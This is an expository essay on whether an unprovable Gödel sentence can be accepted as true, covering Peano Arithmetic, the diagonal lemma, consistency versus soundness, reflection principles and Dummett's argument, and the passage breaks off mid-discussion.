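# Whether an Unprovable Gödel Sentence Can Be Accepted as True, and What That Means for Trust in One's Own Axioms

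## Formal systems, Gödel sentences and arithmetical truth

A Gödel sentence for a formal system is a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. Kurt Gödel published the construction in 1931, in his proof that no consistent system of axioms for elementary arithmetic settles every arithmetical question. Logicians often call the sentence "true but unprovable". It is a theorem that a consistent system cannot prove its Gödel sentence, but calling the sentence true needs further justification, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Some appeal to the truth of the axioms. Others argue that anyone who trusts a system is thereby committed to its consistency, and therefore to the Gödel sentence. Some philosophers reply that a person can accept every axiom without accepting the sentence.

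The dispute matters beyond the Gödel sentence itself because, for the usual systems, that sentence is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent. Deciding whether to accept it therefore means deciding how far to trust the axioms one already reasons from. The same question arises when one reasoner must decide whether to rely on what another has derived from those axioms.

### Formal systems and Peano Arithmetic

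A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms that a computer can list, together with fixed rules of proof. Usually the computer can also decide whether any given string of symbols is an axiom. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. A program can check a proof line by line, but finding proofs is harder. A program can list every theorem by generating every proof in turn, but if a sentence has not appeared after a billion steps, the search so far doesn't show whether it ever will.

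The systems at issue can express elementary arithmetic. Their language has symbols for zero, the successor function (which takes each number to the next), addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary. Each natural number has a standard name, its numeral, which is the zero symbol with the right number of successor symbols attached. The weakest system logicians usually consider here is Robinson arithmetic, or Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists its seven axioms: zero is not a successor, distinct numbers have distinct successors, every number except zero is a successor, and four equations fix addition and multiplication step by step.

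Q suffices for every correct calculation with particular numbers but for few general laws. It does not even prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y. Peano Arithmetic (PA) adds the induction schema,

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x),

where x′ is the successor of x. In words: if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. There is one such axiom for each formula φ of the language, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still recognise them by their shape.

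Let T be any system that contains PA or a translation of PA. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, contains a translation because it can define the natural numbers. A system without multiplication may not qualify. The arithmetic of addition alone is complete, meaning it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and Gödel's theorems do not apply to it.

### Coding formulas and proofs as numbers

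Claims about proofs are claims about strings of symbols, and Gödel connected them to arithmetic by giving every string a number. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* work through his scheme, in which each symbol first gets a code. The zero symbol has code 1 and the equals sign has code 5, so the formula 0 = 0 corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1. Raising the first three primes to these powers and multiplying the results gives a single number, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the formula from 2430. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way, with the codes of the formulas as exponents. The resulting numbers are enormous, but the argument requires only that a program could in principle translate in both directions.

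Under this coding, facts about symbols become facts about numbers. In the notes' scheme, the variables have codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶ and so on, so "n is the code of a variable" is equivalent to the arithmetical claim that n = 2¹²⁺²ʸ for some y.

The case that matters is the relation "x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y". A program can check whether two given numbers stand in this relation, and Q has enough arithmetic to reproduce any check of that kind. There is accordingly a formula Prf(x, y) that Q proves for each pair of numbers that stand in the relation and refutes for each pair that do not. The provability predicate Prov(y) is the formula

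∃x Prf(x, y),

that is, "there is a number x that is the code of a proof of y". With ⌜A⌝ for the numeral of A's code, Prov(⌜A⌝) is an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when T proves A.

Much of what follows depends on an asymmetry in the predicate Prov. If T proves A, then some number is the code of a proof of A, and a finite calculation confirms this, so T also proves Prov(⌜A⌝). If T does not prove A, then T proves of each number separately that it is not the code of a proof of A, but it does not follow that T proves the general statement ¬Prov(⌜A⌝).

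### The diagonal lemma and the sentence G

To construct his sentence, Gödel needed a formula that, in effect, applies to its own code. English has an analogous construction. The diagonalization of a predicate is the sentence formed by writing the predicate after its own quotation. For example, the diagonalization of "is English" is: "is English" is English. The diagonalization of "has an unprovable diagonalization" is: "has an unprovable diagonalization" has an unprovable diagonalization. This sentence is true exactly if the quoted predicate's diagonalization is unprovable. That diagonalization is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true exactly if it is unprovable.

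The diagonal lemma does the same for arithmetic. For every formula Ψ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence θ such that Q proves

θ ↔ Ψ(⌜θ⌝).

Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, give a proof of a few lines. Let d be the function that takes a number m, finds the formula with code m, puts the numeral for m in place of its free variable, and returns the code of the result. A program can compute d, so some formula δ(x, y) represents "y = d(x)" in Q. Now consider the formula α(x),

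∀y[δ(x, y) → Ψ(y)],

and let a be its code. Take θ to be α(a), which is α with the numeral of its own code in place of x. By the definition of d, the code of θ is d(a). Q proves that d(a) is the only y for which δ(a, y) holds, so in Q the sentence θ reduces to Ψ applied to d(a), which is Ψ(⌜θ⌝).

With ¬Prov(x) as the formula Ψ(x), the lemma yields a sentence G such that T proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

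The axioms of Q suffice to prove that G holds if and only if G is not provable in T. Since those axioms are true of the natural numbers, the equivalence is also true. This makes G the canonical Gödel sentence of T. The broader term "Gödelian sentence" applies to any sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability in T. If T has false theorems, such an equivalence may be one of them.

On its face, G is a statement about numbers, though popular accounts describe it as a statement of its own unprovability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this description, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. A later theorem about polynomials makes it possible to rewrite G as the claim that a certain equation has no solution in the natural numbers, although *Logic, Computability,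 and Incompleteness* remarks that nobody would have considered that equation if not for Gödel.

### The two incompleteness theorems

The first incompleteness theorem states that, under suitable assumptions, T neither proves nor refutes G.

Suppose T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, so T proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so it proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) too and is therefore inconsistent. Hence if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

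Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T proves Prov(⌜G⌝), the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, it does not also prove G, so no number codes such a proof, and T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) for each particular n. These results fall short of a contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many separate exclusions. To rule out this situation, Gödel assumed a condition stronger than consistency, which he called ω-consistency: there is no formula A(x) such that T proves ∃x A(x) and also proves ¬A(n) for every number n. If T is ω-consistent, it does not prove ¬G.

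The proof uses this assumption only for existential claims about relations that a program can check. Logicians call this restricted version 1-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for the assumption by diagonalizing a different predicate. His sentence amounts to the claim that for every proof of it there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code, and a consistent T neither proves nor refutes that sentence. Consistency alone does not guarantee the same for G, because some consistent systems refute their own Gödel sentences, as in the example below.

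None of this reasoning mentions truth. The logician Kennedy recounts in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that Gödel first reached incompleteness through an argument that did. Suppose that everything the system proves is true. An arithmetical formula, Prov, picks out the codes of the provable sentences, but no arithmetical formula picks out the codes of the true ones, because if some θ(x) did, the diagonal lemma applied to ¬θ(x) would produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The provable sentences therefore cannot include all the true ones, so some true sentence has no proof in the system. The undefinability of truth is usually named after Alfred Tarski, who published it in 1933. Gödel left this version out of the 1931 paper. He later blamed the prejudices of the period, when many regarded a notion of mathematical truth apart from provability as meaningless. Kennedy allows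 a remote possibility that he had hesitations of his own. He stated the published theorem in terms of consistency and ω-consistency, which concern only what a system proves, so the truth of G became an additional claim.

Con(T) abbreviates the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝). It is true exactly when T is consistent, because T refutes 0 = 1 and an inconsistent system proves every sentence. By the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if T is consistent.

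The reason is that T proves G and Con(T) equivalent. The argument that a consistent T does not prove G uses only elementary reasoning about finite sequences of symbols, and T can reproduce that reasoning on their codes. It therefore proves that Con(T) implies ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is equivalent in T to G. Conversely, a contradictory system proves every sentence, G included, so if there is no proof of G then T is consistent. T can reproduce this reasoning as well. It follows that T proves

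G ↔ Con(T),

and a proof of Con(T) in T would at once give a proof of G, which a consistent T does not have.

To make "T can reproduce that reasoning" precise, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* relies on three conditions, which go back to David Hilbert, Paul Bernays and Martin Löb:

- P1. If T proves A, then T proves Prov(⌜A⌝).
- P2. T proves Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)).
- P3. T proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝).

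P1 is the fact about finite calculations noted earlier. P2 holds because joining proofs of A → B and A, then adding B as the last line, gives a proof of B. P3 requires formalizing the argument for P1 inside the system, which takes about a dozen tedious pages for PA. Given all three, the step from Con(T) to G is short. T proves G → ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so by P1 and P2 it proves that if G is provable, then ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) is provable. By P3 it proves that if G is provable, then Prov(⌜G⌝) is provable too. So T proves that if G is provable, a contradiction is provable. By contraposition, T proves that Con(T) implies ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

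The second theorem depends on how consistency is expressed. If T is consistent, Rosser's provability predicate applies to exactly the same sentences as Prov, yet T proves the consistency statement formed by replacing Prov with Rosser's predicate. The second theorem concerns predicates that satisfy P1 to P3, and Rosser's does not satisfy them all.

### Truth and non-standard models

The standard model of arithmetic consists of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the usual addition and multiplication. An equation between particular numbers is true in it if both sides are equal. "Not", "and" and "if" have their usual meanings. A sentence ∀x A(x) is true if A(n) is true for every natural number n, and ∃x A(x) is true if A(n) is true for at least one. "True" without qualification means true in the standard model.

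The axioms of T do not single this model out if T is consistent. A model of T is any structure in which all the axioms hold. By the first theorem, a consistent T does not prove G, so T + ¬G is also consistent. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent first-order theory has a model, so T + ¬G has one. In that model, some element c satisfies Prf(c, ⌜G⌝). This c cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other natural number, because T proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) for each natural number n, and the theorems of T hold in every model of T. So the model contains at least one element that is not an ordinary number. Logicians call such a model non-standard. It starts with a copy of 0, 1, 2, … and has further elements, each larger than every ordinary number.

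G is false in this model even though no proof of G exists. The element c meets the arithmetical condition that codes of proofs meet, but it does not decode to a finite sequence of formulas. The model shows that the axioms of T are compatible with ¬G, but it is no evidence that G is false of the ordinary numbers. A person who calls G true must therefore have the standard model in mind and some reason to think that G holds there.

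### Π1 sentences, and three degrees of reliability

The form of G affects what such a reason could be. Some conditions on numbers can be checked mechanically, meaning that for any given n, a finite calculation settles whether n meets the condition. A Π1 sentence states that every natural number meets a condition of this kind. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A Σ1 sentence states that at least one number meets such a condition. Prov(⌜A⌝) is Σ1, and Con(T) is Π1 because it amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. G is likewise equivalent to the Π1 claim that no number is the code of a proof of G.

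A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample, and Q can carry out the calculation that verifies it, so Q refutes every false Π1 sentence. If T is consistent and contains Q, it therefore cannot prove a false Π1 sentence, because it would also refute that sentence. Assadi and Salehi state this as an equivalence: a system containing Q is consistent exactly when every Π1 sentence it proves is true. But T may fail to prove a true Π1 sentence, because the sentence can hold for every number without there being a finite proof in T that covers them all.

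Consistency does not guarantee that theorems of more complicated form are true. Soundness does, since T is sound if every arithmetical theorem of T is true. Soundness implies ω-consistency, because if a sound T proves ∃x A(x), then A(n) is true for some n, so ¬A(n) is false and T cannot prove it. ω-consistency in turn implies consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the combination that ω-consistency forbids. The converses of both implications are false.

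The standard example of a system that is consistent but not ω-consistent is PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is this system, since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), contrary to the second theorem. But the system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not code such a proof. The system is therefore ω-inconsistent, and its extra axiom is false. It also shows that a consistent system can refute its own Gödel sentence. The system proves that PA is inconsistent and that any contradiction derivable in PA is derivable in the system itself, so it proves its own inconsistency and hence the negation of its Gödel sentence.

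ω-consistency does not guarantee soundness either. PA together with the false axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent" is ω-consistent, by an argument that parallels the second theorem. Assadi and Salehi speak of "a long road from consistency to soundness", and they mark out stages along it by the number of alternating blocks of quantifiers ("there is", "for every") at the front of a sentence. A theory is Σn-sound if it proves no false sentence with n such blocks, the first of them existential. For each n some theories are Σn-sound without being Σn+1-sound, so the stages never collapse into one another.

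### Reflection principles

Someone who trusts T may want to express that trust in the language of T. The obvious formulation, "everything that T proves is true", is out of reach, because no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. Reflection principles are the substitute. Where the informal version has "A is true", they have the sentence A itself, at the price of a separate axiom for each A. In increasing order of strength, the statements at issue are:

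- Consistency, Con(T): ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝).
- Local reflection: Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, for each sentence A.
- Uniform reflection: ∀x[Prov(⌜A(ẋ)⌝) → A(x)], for each formula A(x).

The dot over the x indicates that the code varies with x. For the number 7, it is the code of the sentence A(7), in which the numeral for 7 replaces the variable.

Local reflection yields consistency by a single choice of instance. Let A be the sentence 0 = 1. The instance is Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1. T proves that 0 is not 1, so by elementary logic ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) follows, and that is Con(T). Since a consistent T does not prove Con(T), it does not prove every instance of local reflection. (By Löb's theorem, it proves an instance only when it already proves A.)

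Local reflection is the special case of uniform reflection in which A has no free variable. The two differ when T proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on but does not prove ∀x A(x). If T can also prove that all these instances are provable, uniform reflection gives ∀x A(x), while local reflection gives back only the individual instances.

The truth of a canonical Gödel sentence G depends only on the weakest of these statements, that T is consistent. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences*, a 2016 paper, gives a short proof that G is true exactly when T is consistent. The proof uses the fact that G is true exactly when T does not prove G. If G is true, then T does not prove it, and a system that fails to prove some sentence is consistent. If T is consistent, then it does not prove G, so G is true. But this argument, like the first incompleteness theorem, assumes that T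 is consistent, and T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A reasoner who works in T and asserts G is therefore relying on something that no proof in T provides, which leaves open what justifies the assertion.

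## What follows from unprovability and what does not

In the informal introduction to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931), Gödel gave a short argument that his sentence is true. The sentence asserts that it is unprovable, and it is unprovable, so it is true. He concluded that a proposition the system cannot decide is still "decided by metamathematical considerations", meaning reasoning about the system instead of within it.

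Early editions of two standard logic textbooks repeated the argument. It is invalid as stated, because a sentence can meet both of its conditions and still be false. Logicians know exactly what must be added to make it valid, and everyone in the philosophical dispute accepts those facts.

### The gap in Gödel's informal argument

Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, reduce the argument to a general pattern:

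- A says about itself that it has the property F.
- A does have the property F.
- Therefore A is true.

In Gödel's setting, "A says about itself that it has F" means that T proves A ↔ F(⌜A⌝), and "A does have F" means that F(⌜A⌝) is true of the natural numbers. If the equivalence is also true, then so is A. But the pattern requires only that T prove the equivalence, which could be false if T is unsound.

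Lajevardi and Salehi turn this gap into a counterexample. Suppose T is consistent but unsound, and let φ be a false sentence that T proves. The diagonal lemma, applied to the formula φ ↔ ¬Prov(x), yields a sentence ψ such that Q proves

ψ ↔ [φ ↔ ¬Prov(⌜ψ⌝)].

Since T proves φ, it proves that the bracket is equivalent to ¬Prov(⌜ψ⌝), and so it proves ψ ↔ ¬Prov(⌜ψ⌝). In the sense just defined, ψ says of itself that it is unprovable. It is in fact unprovable, because Gödel's proof that a consistent T does not prove G uses only this equivalence. But ψ is false. Among the ordinary numbers, φ is false and ¬Prov(⌜ψ⌝) is true, so the bracket is false. The displayed line is true because it is a theorem of Q, so ψ is false too.

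The same construction works for properties other than unprovability. With Prov(x) in place of ¬Prov(x), it produces a sentence that asserts its own provability and is provable.

### What rescues Gödel's own case

This does not affect Gödel's theorems, whose proofs do not use the informal argument. Lajevardi and Salehi also allow that Gödel may have had a further premise in mind. One candidate is soundness. If every theorem of T is true, then so is the equivalence between G and its unprovability, and the argument works. Gödel does assume in his introduction that every provable formula is correct, but he says in the same passage that the exact proof will replace this assumption with a much weaker one. The weaker assumption is ω-consistency.

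ω-consistency does not save the general pattern. Let K be a false sentence such that PA + K is ω-consistent. (If PA is ω-consistent, "PA is ω-inconsistent" is such a sentence.) Let F(x) be the formula "x is the code of K". PA + K proves K, and it proves F(⌜K⌝) by a trivial calculation, so it proves the two equivalent. K therefore says about itself that it has a certain code, and it does have that code, but it is false.

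For ω-consistent theories, the pattern does hold when restricted to Π1 sentences and Π1 properties, which includes Gödel's case. Suppose some Gödelian sentence γ of a consistent T is Π1 and false. Then T proves ¬γ, since Q refutes every false Π1 sentence. But T also proves that each of its Gödelian sentences is equivalent to Con(T), by the same reasoning as for G. Hence T proves ¬Con(T), which makes it ω-inconsistent for the same reason as PA + ¬Con(PA). An ω-consistent T therefore has no false Π1 Gödelian sentences.

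Gödel knew the relevant class of sentences and elsewhere described them as "of the type of Goldbach", but his introduction does not mention the restriction. The theorem did not need a discussion of truth, and Lajevardi and Salehi regret that Gödel included one. They suggest he may have wanted to strike a final blow against David Hilbert's programme for founding mathematics on formal systems, by showing that people can use acceptable reasoning to settle questions that a given system cannot.

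### Two exact results

Gödel's sentence also has a feature that not every Gödelian sentence shares, and it makes even ω-consistency unnecessary. Lajevardi and Salehi (2019), in *On the Arithmetical Truth of Self-Referential Sentences*, separate two properties of a sentence P:

- T proves P ↔ ¬Prov(⌜P⌝).
- P ↔ ¬Prov(⌜P⌝) is true of the natural numbers.

The canonical sentence G has both properties. The short proof that G is true if and only if T is consistent uses only these properties of G, so the result holds for every sentence that has them. The proof does not assume that T's other theorems are true.

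A Gödelian sentence of T is any sentence that T proves equivalent to the statement of its own unprovability in T. The consistency of T does not guarantee that all such sentences are true. *There May Be Many Arithmetical Gödel Sentences* (Lajevardi and Salehi, 2021) proves that they are all true if and only if T is sound.

If T is sound, then any Gödelian sentence γ of T is true. The equivalence γ ↔ ¬Prov(⌜γ⌝) is a theorem of T and therefore true. Since T is sound, it is consistent, so it does not prove γ. Hence ¬Prov(⌜γ⌝) is true, and so is γ.

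For the other direction, suppose T is unsound, and let τ be a false theorem of T. Take the canonical sentence G and form the conjunction τ ∧ G. It is false because τ is false. It is also a Gödelian sentence of T, for the following reason:

1. T proves τ, so T proves (τ ∧ G) ↔ G.
2. By conditions P1 and P2 on the provability predicate, T then proves that τ ∧ G is provable if and only if G is provable.
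3. T proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).
4. Putting these together, T proves (τ ∧ G) ↔ ¬Prov(⌜τ ∧ G⌝).

So if T has any false arithmetical theorem, it has a false Gödelian sentence. If such a T is consistent, it also has a true one, namely G. T proves the two equivalent, and that equivalence is one of its false theorems.

Some conditions stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness guarantee the truth of some Gödelian sentences but not others. In the table, a Π3 sentence has three alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with a universal block.

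| Condition on T | Sentences whose truth it guarantees | Is the condition also necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| T is consistent | the canonical G | yes |
| T + Con(T) is consistent | all Π1 Gödelian sentences | yes |
| T is ω-consistent | all Π3 Gödelian sentences | no |
| T is sound | all Gödelian sentences | yes |

Some philosophers, including Michael Dummett in 1963, have argued that the Gödelian sentences of a consistent system are true. They are therefore right about the canonical ones. For a sentence that is Gödelian only in that T proves it equivalent to its own unprovability, the claim requires T to be sound, not just consistent.

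### A consistent system that refutes its own true Gödel sentence

The system T\* = PA + ¬Con(PA) illustrates these differences. It proves its own inconsistency and refutes its own Gödel sentence, yet it is consistent if PA is. From here on, we assume that PA is consistent, and we write Prov\* for provability in T\* and G\* for the canonical Gödel sentence of T\*.

Because T\* is consistent, G\* is true, even though T\* refutes it. T\* also has false Gödelian sentences, and one of them is 0 = 1. Like any system containing Q, T\* refutes 0 = 1. It also proves that T\* is inconsistent, hence that every sentence has a proof in T\*, and hence Prov\*(⌜0 = 1⌝). So T\* refutes both of the sentences

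0 = 1 and ¬Prov\*(⌜0 = 1⌝),

and since it refutes both, it proves them equivalent. That is all the definition of a Gödelian sentence demands. By the pattern of Gödel's informal argument, 0 = 1 says about itself that it is unprovable in T\*, and it is unprovable in T\*, so 0 should equal 1.

The same reasoning makes every sentence that T\* refutes a Gödelian sentence of T\*, including every false Π1 sentence. T\* also has many true Gödelian sentences, since Lajevardi and Salehi show that Con(T\*) ∧ τ is one for each true sentence τ. In their 2021 paper, they generalise the example and show that every false arithmetical sentence A is a Gödelian sentence of some consistent system. If PA is sound, it does not prove A, so PA + ¬A is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the system stays consistent when we add the statement that PA + ¬A is inconsistent. The resulting system refutes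 A and proves its own inconsistency.

Adding G\* to T\* produces an inconsistent theory, because T\* already proves ¬G\*. Although the Gödel sentence G\* is true, someone who holds the axioms of T\* cannot accept it without contradiction unless they first give up the axiom ¬Con(PA). For any T, adding G is equivalent to adding Con(T), so T + G is consistent exactly when T does not prove its own inconsistency. This is a stronger condition than the consistency of T. Someone who believes that T is sound can ignore the difference, since the axioms of T + G are then all true. Someone who believes only that T is consistent can infer that G is true, but not that G is consistent with the axioms of T.

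According to *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016), a false but consistent theory of arithmetic can be understood as a true description of a structure similar to the natural numbers but distinct from them. T\* is one such theory, and its models, all non-standard, are structures of this kind.

### Whether the false ones deserve the name

Lajevardi and Salehi conclude that one should not speak of "the Gödel sentence" of a system, because an unsound system has Gödelian sentences with different truth values. Christian Bennet and Rasmus Blanck replied that the false ones are not really Gödel sentences. They hold that the equivalence between a sentence and its unprovability should be proved in a sound base system such as PA, not in the system under study, which may be unsound. This excludes the sentence 0 = 1, because PA does not prove it equivalent to its unprovability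 in T\*, unless PA itself has false theorems.

Lajevardi and Salehi (2023) reply in *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)* that they had already considered using a sound base. They also ask what justifies the common assumption among mathematicians that PA is sound, which they regard as closer to an article of faith than to a thesis anyone has argued for. They hope PA is sound but doubt that anyone knows it to be sound, or even consistent. In 2021, however, they themselves called the soundness of PA a reasonable supposition and used it to prove that every unsound extension of PA has a true Gödelian sentence.

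They also argue that a sound base theory has more than one Gödelian sentence. Let IΣn be the fragment of PA that permits induction only for formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, the first of them existential. For each n, PA proves that IΣn is consistent, and the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γn equivalent to "IΣn is consistent, and γn is not provable in PA". Since PA proves the first clause, it also proves that γn is equivalent to the unprovability of γn in PA. So γ95 and γ411 are both Gödelian sentences of PA, but γ95 explicitly includes the consistency of IΣ95, while γ411 includes that of IΣ411.

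This last example concerns what the sentences mean. If PA is sound, they have the same truth value, so the dispute over the word "the" can be set aside when asking whether they are true. The truth of the canonical G depends on an equivalence that is provable in Q, so a person who accepts a few elementary facts about addition and multiplication has no reason to doubt that equivalence. The serious assumption in the argument for G is that T is consistent.

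### What a proof of unprovability already assumes

The common description of G as a sentence that Gödel proved to be both unprovable and true leaves out the premise that T is consistent. Aaronson's *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel* gives the popular form of the argument. If G is true, the system fails to prove a true sentence. If G is false, the system proves it and is therefore unsound. Hence the system is either incomplete or unsound. This argument does not by itself explain why G is true, although many people respond that it does. Its conclusion is a disjunction, and to reach the truth of G one must also rule out the case in which the system proves a falsehood. If G is false, it is equivalent to a false Π1 sentence that Q refutes, so a system that proved G would be inconsistent. Ruling this case out therefore requires only the consistency of T.

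Gödel's informal version appears to avoid this, because it starts from the premise that G is "certainly unprovable". Unprovability, however, is never an innocent premise. If there is even one sentence that T does not prove, T is consistent. PA can establish this too, and for every sentence A it proves

¬Prov(⌜A⌝) → Con(T).

A proof that T does not prove some sentence is also a proof that T is consistent, whatever the sentence is about. Lajevardi and Salehi note that, by the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system can prove that any particular sentence is unprovable in that system. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, but it cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in PA.

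If a system S containing PA proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), the sentence stating that T does not prove G, then S also proves G. This follows because S proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), which is already provable in Q. Human insight is therefore not needed to get from the unprovability of G in T to the truth of G.

For example, PA proves the consistency of its fragment IΣ5, so it proves the canonical Gödel sentence of IΣ5, and it proves that IΣ5 does not prove that sentence. This demonstrates a truth that IΣ5 cannot prove, but the proof uses stronger induction axioms than IΣ5 has. It would not help someone who doubted IΣ5, because every axiom of IΣ5 is also an axiom of PA. If IΣ5 were inconsistent, PA would be too, and would still prove that IΣ5 is consistent.

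Without a stronger system, what remains is a conditional. T proves

Con(T) → G,

and this is the part of Gödel's metamathematical reasoning that someone working in T can reproduce in full. To detach G from it, they need Con(T), which a consistent T does not prove. Lajevardi and Salehi cite the logician George Boolos and the philosopher Panu Raatikainen for the same point, that whoever is to "see" the truth of G must see that T is consistent.

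T also proves that G implies Con(T), so anyone who accepts the theorems of T and either sentence can derive the other. Accepting G is therefore no more cautious than accepting Con(T). Whatever entitles a reasoner to accept G must also entitle them to accept Con(T), whether the entitlement comes from evidence for consistency, the truth of the axioms, or the act of trusting them.

### Other undecided sentences

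A sentence is independent of T if T neither proves nor refutes it. If T is ω-consistent, G is independent of T. But independence alone is a poor guide to whether a sentence is true, and how much we can infer from it depends on the sentence's form.

If a theory T contains Q and does not refute a Π1 sentence, then that sentence is true, because Q refutes every false Π1 sentence. Goldbach's conjecture is the usual example. If it were false, a computer could confirm a counterexample by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller primes, and the calculation could be formalized as a refutation in PA. So if PA does not refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

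This does not offer an easy way to prove the conjecture. Showing that PA does not refute it means showing that PA does not prove its negation, which again requires the consistency of PA. A mathematician might realistically hope to show that if PA is consistent, then PA does not refute the conjecture. If the proof used only methods available in PA, then PA would also prove that Con(PA) implies Goldbach's conjecture. Much like G, the conjecture would then be true if PA is consistent, and derivable from that assumption by elementary means.

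Rosser's sentence R is also Π1, because only finitely many numbers smaller than a given proof of R could code a proof of ¬R. If T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R, so R is true. Assadi and Salehi extend this result to every Π1 sentence that T proves equivalent to its own unprovability in Rosser's sense. The corresponding claim for Π1 Gödelian sentences is false, because the earlier example of 0 = 1 in the case of T\* is a counterexample.

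T\* also shows that a person can accept a Rosser sentence without accepting consistency, even though the usual argument for the sentence starts from consistency. Let R\* be the Rosser sentence of T\*. Unlike G\*, R\* is independent of T\*, so a person who holds the axioms of T\* can add R\* without contradiction. T\* cannot prove that R\* implies Con(T\*), because it refutes Con(T\*) and would then refute R\* as well. In this respect, accepting G requires more than accepting R.

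The twin prime conjecture has a different form. It states that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If it is false, there is some n beyond which no such pairs occur, but no finite calculation could confirm this for a given n, since every larger number would have to be checked. PA might therefore be unable to refute the conjecture even if it is false, just as it might be unable to prove it if it is true. A proof that PA does not decide the conjecture would not, by itself, be evidence for or against it. The conjecture would still be either true or false in the standard model, and adding the wrong answer to PA would produce a consistent but unsound system.

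Set theorists disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value. The hypothesis states that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the hypothesis. The natural numbers do not settle it either, because it is about arbitrary sets of real numbers, not arithmetic. Appealing to the soundness of set theory is also difficult because, as Lajevardi and Salehi observe, there is no agreed definition of soundness for it. Some set theorists believe in a single universe of sets that makes every set-theoretic sentence true or false. Others, including Joel David Hamkins, hold that there are many universes and that no single one captures all the truths. Lajevardi and Salehi add that even believers in a single universe would have difficulty defining soundness,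 and that under some candidate definitions one "sound" theory might prove the continuum hypothesis while another refutes it.

The canonical Gödel sentence of ZFC concerns only natural numbers, and it is true if and only if ZFC is consistent. Someone with grounds for believing that ZFC is consistent can therefore accept the sentence as true, even if they hold that the continuum hypothesis has no truth value.

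## The view that the sentence is true because the axioms are true

Most people learn to count and calculate before they meet the axioms of PA, and they then recognise the axioms as true of something they already understand. Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, finds this picture hard to resist, and it gives a simple reason to accept G. If the axioms of T are true of the natural numbers, so are its theorems, which means that T is consistent and the canonical G is true. Gaifman (2000), in *What Godel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, contrasts G with the continuum hypothesis, because we know the truth value of G for reasons as good as any.

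Philosophers usually defend this view in one of two ways. Michael Dummett's argument starts from the numerical instances of G, and an older one by Alfred Tarski starts from the truth of the axioms.

### Dummett's argument from the instances

Let A(x) be the formula ¬Prf(x, ⌜G⌝), which holds of a number exactly when that number does not code a proof of G in T. Q proves that G is equivalent to ∀x A(x). Dummett (1963), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem*, claimed that we can recognise G as true whenever T is an intuitively correct system for arithmetic. Sandu (2020), in *Gödelian sentences and semantic arguments*, quotes his reasoning, which comes to this:

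1. Each of the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2), … is true.
2. The natural numbers are 0, 1, 2, … and nothing else, so ∀x A(x) is true.
3. G is equivalent to ∀x A(x), so G is true.

A finite calculation settles each instance, just as it settles 2 + 2 = 4. The step from the instances to the generalisation needs more justification, because all the instances hold even in the non-standard models in which G is false. The axioms of T allow the extra elements of those models, but a person who means to talk only about 0, 1, 2, … excludes them. Dummett held that we know this step to be correct "on the strength of our clear intuitive conception of the structure of the model". If he is right, our understanding of arithmetic includes something that the axioms of T do not capture, and that understanding entitles us to accept G.

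### What supports the instances

Nobody has carried out infinitely many calculations, so there must be some general reason to believe that every instance is true. In the spring of 2003, the logicians Torkel Franzén and Neil Tennant argued on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics about what that reason is.

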